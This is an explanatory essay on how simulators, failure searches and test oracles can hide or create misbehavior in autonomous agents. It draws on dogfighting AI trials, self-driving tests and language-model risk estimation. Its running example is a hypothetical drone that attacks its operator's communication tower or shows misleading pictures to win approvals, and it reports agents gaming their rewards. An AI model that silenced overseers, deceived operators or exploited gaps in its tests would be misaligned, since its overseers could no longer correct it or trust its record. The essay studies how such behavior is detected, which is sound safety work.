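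The calculation is only as accurate as the 1 percent figure, which has to cover the sensors as well as the software. If the missing trigger is jammed satellite navigation, both the agent and the geofence mechanism may calculate that the drone is inside the fence while it flies out. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by software that mishandled false spikes in sensor data. They took it as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system that otherwise has backups. Engineers may also be wrong about the agent and the mechanism for the same reason, for example if they tuned both in the same simulator.

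The evidence for the mechanism still holds after engineers retrain the agent, as long as the mechanism stays the same and its proof holds for any command. Engineers can therefore spend years checking one geofence and use it with every new policy. But the geofence would not prevent an attack on a tower inside the fence. Testers who relied on clean missions alone would still need about 3,000 of them with each new policy to claim that such attacks happen in fewer than one in a thousand missions.

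## How simulator errors hide misbehavior and how they create it

The calculation for clean records assumed a 1 percent chance that the simulator leaves out whatever would trigger a failure. Real simulators leave out a great deal of the world and include things that do not exist in it. Researchers often express the resulting simulation-to-reality gap as one number. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define it as a policy's score in simulation minus its real-world score on the same measure.

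That number combines two effects. A simulator hides misbehavior when it lacks the object, person or sensor fault that the misbehavior depends on. It creates misbehavior when the agent takes an opportunity that doesn't exist in reality.

A US program to teach AI agents to dogfight shows how simulator errors can hide misbehavior. In early simulations, the agents consistently beat human pilots. But those simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, program manager Ryan Hefron said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An agent could make a turn that would damage a real aircraft, and the simulation would record only a win. The team added the structural limits before the agents flew real aircraft.

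Simulator errors can create misbehavior, as Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, a study of robots that learn to navigate rooms. They scanned a laboratory, built a copy of it in a simulator called Habitat, and ran nine navigation programs in both. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, while the real robot stopped. Some programs had learned to use the sliding to cut corners through space that no real robot could cross. The correlation between the programs' success rates in simulation and in the laboratory was only 0.18. On a measure that also rewards short routes, nine of the 36 pairs of programs changed order between simulation and the laboratory.

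A misbehavior that depends on a simulator flaw can still do harm in the real world. If the drone learned to fly through a simulated hillside, it might fly into a real one. Testers who see many such flaws may also start to dismiss real dangers as simulator bugs. Some of the surprises that defenders of simulation cite, such as the hide-and-seek agents' box riding, show which flaws agents learn to exploit, but not what a real robot could do.

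### How small errors add up

Small simulator errors at each step can add up to a large error over a whole mission. Suppose a policy earns a reward between 0 and R at each step, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. The policy's value is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, which is at most R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ).

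The simulator's errors enter through the probabilities of what happens next. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is the largest difference in the chance they give to any event. Suppose this distance between the simulator and reality is at most ε in every situation and for every action. An error at one step can then change the value by at most ε times the largest possible future reward, γR/(1 − γ). The same can happen at every later step, and the discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). The simulated and real values can therefore differ by up to

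γεR / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and R = 1, this comes to 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the simulated rewards are also wrong by up to 0.01 per step, the version of the formula in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) adds 0.01/(1 − γ), or 1 point.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this standard bound is somewhat too pessimistic, because it lets the errors add up to more than the whole probability. When the rewards are correct, their exact bound is

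R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which gives 9.0 in the example. The difference matters more for poor simulators. With ε = 0.02, the standard formula gives an impossible 198 on the 100-point scale, and the exact one gives 66.

The worst case can occur with only two states. In the simulator, the agent stays in a good state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. In reality, at each step it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of moving to a bad state that gives no reward and that it can never leave.

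By the same reasoning, an accurate simulator could hide a lot of misbehavior. Suppose Hamilton's drone has a 1 percent chance of finishing its mission after each step, so that missions last about 100 steps. At each step that continues the mission, it has a one in a thousand chance of meeting a situation in which it attacks the communication tower. A simulator that lacked this situation would be wrong by only 0.001 per step, but it would show no attacks, while the real drone would attack in about 9 percent of its missions.

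These are worst cases. Errors often cancel, and many occur in situations the agent never enters. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the difference in value, in its proof, as a sum of one-step errors along the path the policy takes in the real world, so which errors matter depends on the policy. Testers also cannot measure ε in every situation, so they cannot rely on the bound calculated for a real simulator.

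Training makes this problem worse because it selects the policy by its simulated score. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound, which is 18 points in the example.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a training algorithm compares 1,000 strategies for the drone, each of which really succeeds in 70 percent of missions. The simulator's estimate of each success rate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three percentage points. The simulator is right on average, but the algorithm keeps the strategy with the highest score, and the largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations, or nearly ten percentage points. The winner's simulated success rate will therefore be about 80 percent.

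Running the winner more times in the same simulator would not reduce this error, and searching over more strategies slowly increases it. The winner's score is too high by about 2.5σ with 100 strategies and 4.9σ with a million.

The example exaggerates the effect in two ways. Similar strategies share many of their errors, so a thousand of them may behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. Real strategies also differ in quality. If their true quality varies as much as the simulator's errors do, the winner's score is too high by about 2.3σ, and the winner is usually better than average too. But many small errors that average out to zero are enough to inflate the winner's score, even without a single large flaw like the valley that wrongly hid the drone from radar.

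Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of overestimate the simulation optimization bias. They consider a simulator with uncertain settings ξ, such as masses and friction. J(θ, ξ) is the expected score of policy θ under those settings. Developers draw n sets of settings at random and search for the policy with the highest average score across them, Ĵₙ(θ). The bias is

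E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0,

where E is an average over the possible settings and each maximum is over policies. The first term is the winning score that developers can expect to see. The second is the best average score that any one policy could achieve over all the settings. The first term cannot be smaller, because the search can fit the policy to the particular settings drawn. The bias shrinks as n grows.

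Muratore and colleagues also tested policies on two real machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its center and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a simulator with fixed settings solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed every trial with the pole and succeeded in only two with the ball, where each policy had 40 trials.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In September 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a contest among eight teams to build agents that could win a dogfight between two F-16s. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the contest worked. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator around an open-source model of how aircraft fly. Agents first fought the laboratory's own programs, then each other. In August 2020 the winning agent, from a small company called Heron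 Systems, faced a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign "Banger."

Heron's agent won 5–0, and Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization. In each fight the agent turned straight toward its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment. In earlier fights with other agents, it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force and Navy training rules normally forbid pilots to attack head-on or come within 500 feet of each other. The distance prevents accidents and keeps pilots from flying into debris from an aircraft destroyed at close range.

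Banger survived longest in the fifth fight, after giving up standard tactics. Banger turned hard, dived to 13,000 feet and tried to draw the agent toward the ground, but the agent soon got behind Banger and won again.

The simulator's rules help explain the head-on attack. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes these rules and Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second. The simulator did not model bullets. An agent damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a cone 2 degrees wide, between 500 and 3,000 feet in front of the agent's nose. The damage per second rose linearly from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet.

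The simulator also gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation. A real aircraft must estimate its opponent's direction with imperfect sensors. At 3,000 feet the cone is about 105 feet across, so aiming with an error of one degree could leave the opponent on the edge of the cone. The agent could also adjust its controls 50 times per second. Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator, credited it with "superhuman aiming ability" in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*.

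DARPA's program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, suggested that the agent might have gained an advantage by "latching onto some weird digital artifact," according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features. Banger also had to fight in virtual reality, and the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which entered its own agent, pointed out that fighter pilots do not usually train that way.

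Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons course 5–0, so the human defeat did not depend on a trick only Heron's agent found. Both agents may have been better than people at this version of a dogfight, or the simulator may have favored both.

Heron's tactic shows how one simulator can both create and hide misbehavior. Perfect information probably made the head-on attack more effective than it would be in a real aircraft, so training rewarded it more. The simulator also ended each fight when one aircraft's health reached zero, so the winner never had to fly through debris. A useful follow-up test would add realistic sensor noise and continue each fight for a few seconds after the kill. If the same agent still won and survived, there would be much less reason to suspect that its tactic depended on simulator errors.

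### From the simulator to the X-62A

The contest was a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution, the DARPA dogfighting program that Hefron later managed. In December 2022 four organizations flew their agents on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later flew the barrier-function tests. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". It did not describe or quantify the differences, so outsiders cannot use them to judge the simulator's accuracy.

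In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other while closing nose to nose at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights, and Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they never had to take over in the earlier flights either. Officials refused to disclose who won. *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (Defense One, 2024) reports that they acknowledged remaining gaps between simulated and real tests, and that some behavior differed from what they expected.

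By then the team had addressed some of the 2020 simulator's omissions. It trained and tested the agents for compliance with collision-avoidance requirements and combat training rules, according to a program update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024). The aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). This is good evidence that developers can correct omissions they know about. Pilots had long since written down the rules for safe dogfighting, but nobody has a similar list of the ways a learned agent might silence its operator.

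The absence of interventions is encouraging but proves little about reliability. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without an intervention, that would show only that it needs one in fewer than about 13 percent of flights. But Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights. The crew could also switch between versions of an agent in the air. The record therefore covers many versions, none of which flew often.

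Such rapid changes also let developers remove a known error quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which tested its own agents on the X-62A, said its team could update agents from flight data and fly them again within hours (AFRL).

### The missile-evasion flights

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its agents had flown the X-62A in Have Remy, a project with students of the Air Force Test Pilot School in which the agents had to dodge missiles. According to Aerospace America, the company first trained dozens of agents in simple simulators with randomized conditions, then moved the best to more detailed simulators. At least five reached the final stage, about half a dozen live flights in the fall of 2025. The Aviationist reports that these flights covered more than 100 test points and followed billions of simulated missions.

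Most of the maneuvers were familiar to the crew, such as rolling upside down and pulling, but one was not. Pilots normally bank into a turn and pull. To go left, an agent instead banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats, and then went into a dive. This method may be sensible for an aircraft with nobody on board, and the published accounts do not suggest that it came from a simulator error. But a score based only on escaping the missile would not measure how the maneuver felt to the crew.

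The participants agreed that their method had carried the agents' skills from simulation to flight. They were not judging whether the agents escaped every missile, and in some scenarios escape was impossible. But the missile in the live flights was also simulated, so the flights could test the simulator's model of the aircraft but not its model of the missile. If the simulated missile turned too slowly, an agent could have learned to exploit that error and would have escaped in flight just as it had in simulation.

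### What each remedy can fix

*Randomizing the simulator's settings* mainly reduces the misbehavior that simulator errors create. Developers vary settings such as masses, friction and delays during training, so a strategy that depends on one exact value no longer scores well. In the example with 1,000 strategies, suppose the algorithm averages each strategy's score over 25 versions of the simulator with independent errors. The standard deviation of the error falls from σ to σ/5, and the winning strategy's score is too high by about two percentage points instead of ten.

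Muratore and colleagues found that most policies trained with randomized simulator settings worked on the real machines without further training. In simulation, these policies also worked across a wider range of ball weights, friction and delays. But randomization does not remove an error that every version of the simulator shares. A robot could train in a thousand simulated rooms with different floors and still learn to slide along walls if every room allowed it.

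Randomization can also expose hidden misbehavior if the trigger is an unusual value of something the simulator already contains. If the drone attacks the tower only when orders arrive late, varying the radio delay may reveal this, but only if the simulator includes the tower.

Testing in a second simulator is a good way to catch exploits if the two simulators' errors are independent. The strategy that scored 80 percent in the first simulator would score about 70 percent on average in the second, because nobody selected it for the second simulator's errors. The drop would warn the testers, but they would lose that warning if developers also used the second simulator to choose among agents. In Have Remy, the company promoted the best performers at each level, so the scores that earned promotion were probably somewhat too high.

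A second simulator reveals misbehavior hidden by the first only if it includes what the first left out. Two teams working separately may make different mistakes about air resistance but both leave out the tower. Agreement between simulators is therefore much better evidence that a strategy doesn't exploit a simulator error than that nothing is missing from the simulators.

*Correcting the simulator from live data* can address both effects. Kadian and colleagues found the wall-sliding problem by running the same programs on a real robot. After they adjusted a few simulator settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rose from 0.18 to 0.844, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. They chose the settings for their high correlation, so 0.844 is probably a little too high.

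*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found an even larger improvement with vision systems for robots. In an existing set of simulated tasks, the correlation with real results was −0.475, so systems that did better in simulation tended to do worse on robots. In simulations built to match the real experiments, the correlation was 0.895. This comparison covered only four tasks.

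Developers can also use real-world data to choose the range of simulator settings they randomize. *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (2022) compares several methods. SimOpt runs the current policy on the real robot, replays the run in simulation, adjusts the settings to reduce the difference between the two, and repeats this as the policy changes. DROID instead uses recordings of human demonstrations, which may not include the situations where a trained agent would find a simulator error. BayRn uses only the resulting policy's score on the real robot.

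The score used to choose simulator settings must come from the real robot. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) warns that choosing settings that raise the simulated score can just make the simulated task easier.

Of the three remedies, only live data can reveal something that nobody thought to model. Someone must still notice the discrepancy and add its cause to the simulator. Adjusting the settings alone may hide the omission. For example, if real orders sometimes fail to arrive because a hill blocks the tower, engineers could match the average loss by making the simulated radio less reliable everywhere, but the simulator would still contain no tower. Live data used to correct the simulator cannot also validate it, so testers need new flights afterward.

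### How much fidelity is enough

Companies that test self-driving cars face the same choices on a larger scale. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries said they test. They judged a simulator's fidelity by what it was used to test. A simulator good enough for testing how a car plans its route may be useless for testing how its cameras cope with reflections, shadows or poor light. Software simulation also cannot reveal hardware failures or delays, so the companies add real components, then whole vehicles, test tracks and public roads.

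One practitioner said that engineers often have to compress a trained network to fit the car's computer, and that it may then behave differently from the version they tested. Even a perfect model of the road would not prevent this. For the drone, testers would need to run the exact software it will use in flight, on the same kind of computer.

Song and colleagues relied on participants' accounts and did not inspect any company's tests. Seven of the nine participants also came through the researchers' own contacts, so the study cannot show how common these practices are. Its central finding still agrees with the US military's rule that each accreditation covers one stated use, and with the mathematics, in which a simulator error matters only if the policy encounters it.

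This makes fidelity easier to judge for a suspected misbehavior than for an unknown one. Testers who want to find out whether the drone attacks the communication tower can list what the simulator must contain, and that list may not include an exact model of the engine. They cannot make such a list for misbehavior that nobody has imagined, so they cannot tell which simplifications are harmless. The practitioners had a similar problem with driving situations. They could keep adding situations from road data, but had no established way to tell when they had enough.

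The gap also affects agents built on language models, even though both the test and the real task take place in software. Liu and colleagues divide it into four parts: what the agent observes, what actions it can take, how the environment responds and what the reward measures. In real use, requests contain errors, tools overlap, calls time out and some actions are expensive, but a test environment may leave out these problems.

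They illustrate the first part with results from an earlier study of older models. When the instructions were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate in using software tools rose from 13.5 to 28.5 percent, and Qwen3-Next's from 5.5 to 46.5 percent. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the tool accepted only English. A test entirely in English would have hidden this failure.

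Liu and colleagues propose borrowing randomization from robotics, for example by adding typing errors, misleading tools and failed calls to tests. Their paper is a research agenda and does not show that this would close the gap. Like varying the drone's radio delay, randomization would mostly expose failures whose triggers someone had thought to include. Developers of software agents can often collect records of real use more easily than aircraft testers can, and turn the surprises they find into new tests.

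## Searching for rare failures

A simulator may be able to produce the trigger for a misbehavior but never do so in random runs because the trigger is too rare. Failure search uses an optimizer or a learned adversary to look for such triggers. The attacks on KataGo showed how well this can work in a board game, where every legal move is a fair test. But almost any car or aircraft will crash under extreme enough conditions, for example if an oncoming car swerves into its lane at the last moment. Testers therefore want to find the failures that are likely to happen and to know how likely they are.

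### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an approaching collision and tells them to climb or descend.

1. The testers list the disturbances, which are the random influences on the system under test, such as gusts of wind or the maneuvers of other pilots. A probability model gives p(x | s), the chance of disturbance x in situation s.
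2. A second agent, the adversary, takes control of the disturbances. At each time step it picks one, and the simulator calculates how the system responds. The system itself does not change.
3. The run ends when the system fails or time runs out. The adversary learns from its reward and tries again.

The reward has three parts:

- R_E, a large bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from a failure
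- log p(x | s) at every step before the end

The adversary uses the miss distance d to measure whether it is getting closer to a failure. The logarithms steer it toward likely failures, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one route to a failure needs two disturbances that each have a 1 percent chance, and another needs one disturbance with a 0.1 percent chance. The penalty is 4.6 points for each of the two disturbances, or 9.2 in total, and 6.9 for the single one. The adversary will choose the single disturbance, which is ten times as likely as the pair.

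Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as compiled software and could not see its internal state, so their adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. A failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found 18 of these near collisions in 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 in 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

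These figures do not measure how often ACAS X fails, because the team started from encounters that were already likely to end badly. In some of the three-aircraft cases, all the aircraft received conflicting messages and the system told them to fly at the same vertical rate, so they kept approaching each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw, so finding it is good evidence that the search finds real problems, but not that it finds new ones. When a search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the adversary had missed it.

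They also ran ACAS X alongside the older system it was to replace, and rewarded the adversary for encounters in which only one of the two failed. Out of 2,700 starting encounters, 10 led to failures of ACAS X alone and 22 to failures of the older system alone. The same comparison would suit a newly retrained drone, with the adversary looking for missions in which the new policy misbehaves and the old one does not. This could show where retraining had made the drone's behavior worse, though it would not restore the count of clean missions.

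### From finding failures to measuring them

A search that finds a failure does not give the failure rate. Importance sampling does, by making failures common in the test and then correcting for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in real use. The testers draw n sets of conditions from a different distribution q, under which failures happen often, and calculate

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

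where F is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The weight p/q shrinks each failure by as much as the test exaggerated its conditions.

Suppose long radio delays occur in one real mission out of 1,000, and the drone attacks the communication tower in half of the missions that have them, so the true rate is one attack in 2,000 missions. The testers run 200 simulated missions and give half of them a long delay. They see about 50 attacks and weight each one by the real frequency of long delays divided by the simulated frequency, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then 50 × 0.002/200 = 0.0005, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 12 percent of the rate. Random testing would need about 133,000 missions for the same precision.

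The estimate is right on average as long as q gives every failure some chance of appearing, but a poor q can make it badly wrong in any single test. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Suppose the drone also attacks in one out of every 1,000 missions with an ordinary delay. The true rate is then about 0.0015, three times as high. In about 90 percent of tests, none of the 100 missions with an ordinary delay would include such an attack, and the testers would still report about 0.0005. If one such attack appeared, its weight would be almost 2, and the estimate would jump to about 0.0105, seven times too high.

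### Fewer tests for self-driving cars

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to traffic. They obtained p by modeling ordinary drivers from recorded data. They then trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, and with what probability, while the other cars drove normally. Most moments in traffic carry no risk and would have obscured the few that do, so the team removed them from the training data, typically leaving less than 1 percent of the time steps.

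On a simulated two-lane highway, with tests 400 meters long, estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent would take 190 million tests with normal traffic. With the trained traffic it took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. For trips of 25 kilometers the reduction was smaller, at about 940 times. The car crashed in roughly one test out of 300 with the trained traffic and one out of 6 million with normal traffic, so the crash rate would have looked 20,000 times too high without the weights. Once the weights were applied, the two estimates agreed, including for separate types of crash.

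The team then drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer simulated traffic around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With normal traffic, each track would have required more than 20 million tests. Importance sampling therefore avoids much of the testing needed to build a long failure-free record, because testers no longer have to wait for failures to occur. But the tests varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, so the estimated rate would not include crashes that depended on rain or a faulty traffic light.

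### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Feng and colleagues could measure how dangerous each moment was. For many failures, testers learn only at the end of a run whether the agent failed, and if it almost never does, an adversary has little to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, addressed this by using earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often.

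Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. After fewer than 300,000 training runs, it fell about once in 110,000 runs, so a 95 percent chance of seeing a single fall would have required more random test runs than the training itself took. The researchers recorded starting positions and outcomes throughout training and fitted a neural network to predict the chance of a fall. They then drew a batch of starting positions, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until it fell. This took a median of 33 runs. For an agent that drove a simulated racing car, the median was 5 runs, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

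They also used the predictions to choose q. If f(x) is the predicted chance of failure from starting position x, the most precise estimate comes from drawing positions in proportion to p(x)√f(x). Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three this way took 14 times fewer runs than random testing for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. These savings are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because an estimate of the rate has to cover all the ways of failing.

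The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures. That is reasonable for falls and collisions, which become rarer as an agent gains skill, but strategies that exploit the reward can become more common. The hide-and-seek agents began riding boxes only late in training, so records of earlier versions would have contained no examples of it. A predictor trained on early versions of Hamilton's drone might learn which hills those versions hit and direct the tests there, while the attack on the tower appeared only in the final version.

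### Commercial trucks and language models

Researchers had mostly tried these methods on academic software, which fails more easily than commercial products. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, with support from Torc Robotics. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the search added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs.

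The team trained two search methods for 1,000 runs each and then tested each in 300 more. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in about 95 percent of its test runs, while diffusion-based failure sampling caused only nine collisions in its own. The diffusion-based method starts from random sequences of errors, keeps the 30 percent that bring the truck closest to a collision, trains a generative model to produce similar sequences, and repeats the process.

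The method with nine collisions may still be the more useful one, because its error sequences were more varied and far more probable under the assumed sensor noise than those from adaptive stress testing. Adaptive stress testing produced hundreds of collisions, but most followed one pattern of error, so they revealed only a few distinct failures. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the nine collisions, so only the other five counted as faults of the planner. Generative models can also miss failures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), one reached a coverage of 0.80 when researchers compared its output with failures from random simulation, and it missed some of the rarest failures.

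For language models, the probabilities are easier to get because the model assigns one to every output. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often models give harmful answers to a given request. They made a less safe version of a model by altering its internal activity, drew answers from that version, and weighted them by p/q. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

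Their ordinary sampling also shows how much a single trial can miss. One small open model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of harmful requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when it answered each 10,000 times. Minor rewording could change the probability for a request by several orders of magnitude, so an exact estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that does not use the unsafe version. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort toward partial answers that seem likely to become harmful.

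### When the adversary hacks its own reward

An adversary that learns from reward can also exploit flaws in that reward. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, encountered this problem while testing a mobile robot that carries parts around a factory. The adversary controlled how a simulated worker walked, and its task was to make the robot hit the worker. The robot's controller predicted where people would go, and in most tests laser scanners also triggered an emergency stop when somebody came too close.

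A collision earned the adversary between 100 and 200 points and ended the run. To guide it toward collisions, the researchers also gave it up to 1 point per time step for being near the robot while the robot was moving. The worker learned to walk in front of the robot, set off an emergency stop, step back so that the robot started again, and repeat this until time ran out. This earned points for closeness, much as the boat-racing agent had earned points by circling in its lagoon. The worker's behavior sometimes stalled the simulations completely. Ending a run when the worker lingered in the scanner zone reduced the problem but did not remove it.

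The researchers then changed the reward so that the adversary received only the highest risk score of the whole run. The adversary could no longer increase its reward by repeating a medium risk, and the researchers saw no more reward hacking. It found more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 comparisons with the new reward, up from 19 with the old one. One of its finds was a real design flaw, a gap between the areas the scanners covered. However, it did not find many more types of collision than random sampling. It found more types in four of nine test settings and fewer in one.

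Huck and colleagues noticed the problem because the worker behaved so oddly and the runs took so long. A subtler hack could go unnoticed, leaving testers to believe that they had searched hard for failures, found few, and shown the robot to be safe.

Adversaries can also earn their reward by causing failures that reveal no fault in the tested agent. In driving tests, the easiest way to cause a collision is to cut in so closely that no driver could react. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) gave its adversary 30 points for a collision only if the adversary had left the other car a safe distance when it began its maneuver. If it had started too close, it lost points in proportion to the shortfall. A second search then varied the starting positions and speeds and replayed the adversary's successful maneuvers. The combination found 60 to 70 percent more valid failures than the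 learned adversary alone. *Dynasto* could base its rules on an international standard for highway test scenarios, but no such standard describes what an operator might reasonably do to an armed drone.

### Errors in the probabilities

All these methods except simple failure-hunting depend on p, which for physical systems comes from a model of the world. In the radio example, if long delays occur in one real mission out of 100 instead of the modeled one in 1,000, the true attack rate is ten times the estimate. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that testers of autonomous systems rarely have an explicit probability model.

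Lee and colleagues found one such error in their own results. Some of their near collisions happened because a pilot suddenly climbed or dived toward another aircraft. Real pilots would do this even less often than the model predicted, because ACAS X alerts them to nearby traffic well before it orders a maneuver, and the simulator left out the effect of those alerts. This kind of error wastes the developers' time, but if the simulator instead made a common failure look improbable, the adversary would pass over it.

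Warner and colleagues simulated the largest sensor errors that a safety requirement would permit, so they did not have to measure real sensor noise. If the truck's sensors meet the requirement, its real collision rate should be no higher than the simulated one. The approach is sensible when engineers can write such a requirement, as they can for a position sensor, but they could hardly write one for a human operator's decisions.

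The simulator can also be wrong about whether a failure happens. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran the same driving scenarios in a simple and a detailed simulator, which sometimes disagreed about whether the car had failed. A search in the simple simulator can therefore pursue collisions that would not occur in the detailed one, or miss collisions that would. The team trained a classifier to predict when the two would agree, and used the slower, detailed simulator when it predicted they wouldn't. On average, this found 2.1 times as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone, counting only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, though the team did not check them on a real road.

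### Which misbehavior a search can find

Suppose the drone that attacks its operator at the eleventh refusal asks for permission 20 times in a mission, and the operator refuses each request with a probability of 10 percent. Eleven or more refusals would then occur in about one mission out of 1.4 million, so random testing would almost certainly miss the attack. If testers made refusals as common as approvals, the attack would appear in about 41 percent of missions, and they could use the weights to estimate its true rate.

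Adaptive stress testing could do much worse on the same problem. If d is the drone's closest approach to the operator, it can't guide the search, because the drone behaves the same after ten refusals as after none. Each refusal lowers the adversary's score by 2.3 points and each approval by only 0.1, so the adversary would learn to approve everything unless it happened on eleven refusals by chance. A search guided by near misses is good at finding collisions, falls and departures from an assigned area, where the system gets measurably closer to failure, but poor at finding behavior that switches on abruptly. Spreading the tests widely over the conditions can work better for such behavior.

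Either approach works only on a drone that has already learned to attack. The adversary changes the surroundings of a fixed policy, so it cannot reveal a strategy that the drone would discover only after another month of training. To look for those strategies, testers would have to keep training copies of the drone under the same reward and watch what they learn. This matters most for an agent that will keep learning while in use.

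Testers must also define failure before the search starts. If they define it as the destruction of the tower, the search would miss a drone that destroyed a relay station instead. A broader definition, such as any mission in which the drone's own actions stop the operator's orders from arriving, would cover both. It would still miss a drone that won approvals by showing the operator misleading pictures, because the orders would keep arriving and the adversary would receive no bonus for finding it.

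## Whether testers would recognize the misbehavior

A failure search can report only what its definition of failure covers. Ordinary test runs are limited in a similar way, because a person or a program has to decide after each run whether the agent behaved correctly. Software engineers call the means of deciding a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one the test oracle problem. A calculator is enough to check a program that squares numbers, but *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) explains that it can be extremely hard to decide whether the behavior of autonomous systems such as drones meets the requirements.

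In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if it accepts only acceptable runs, and complete if it accepts all of them. An unsound oracle lets misbehavior pass, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete. When testers have no automatic oracle, a person has to judge each run.

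### Two missions with the same score

Suppose Hamilton's drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys and may fire unless it receives a refusal. Testers run two simulated missions with eight sites each. In the first, the operator refuses two sites and the drone destroys the other six. In the second, the operator refuses the first site, and the drone destroys the communication tower and then six of the remaining seven sites, the most its fuel allows. Both missions score 60, and both summaries show six sites destroyed, no friendly aircraft or vehicles lost and the drone safely home, so an oracle based on the training reward would accept both.

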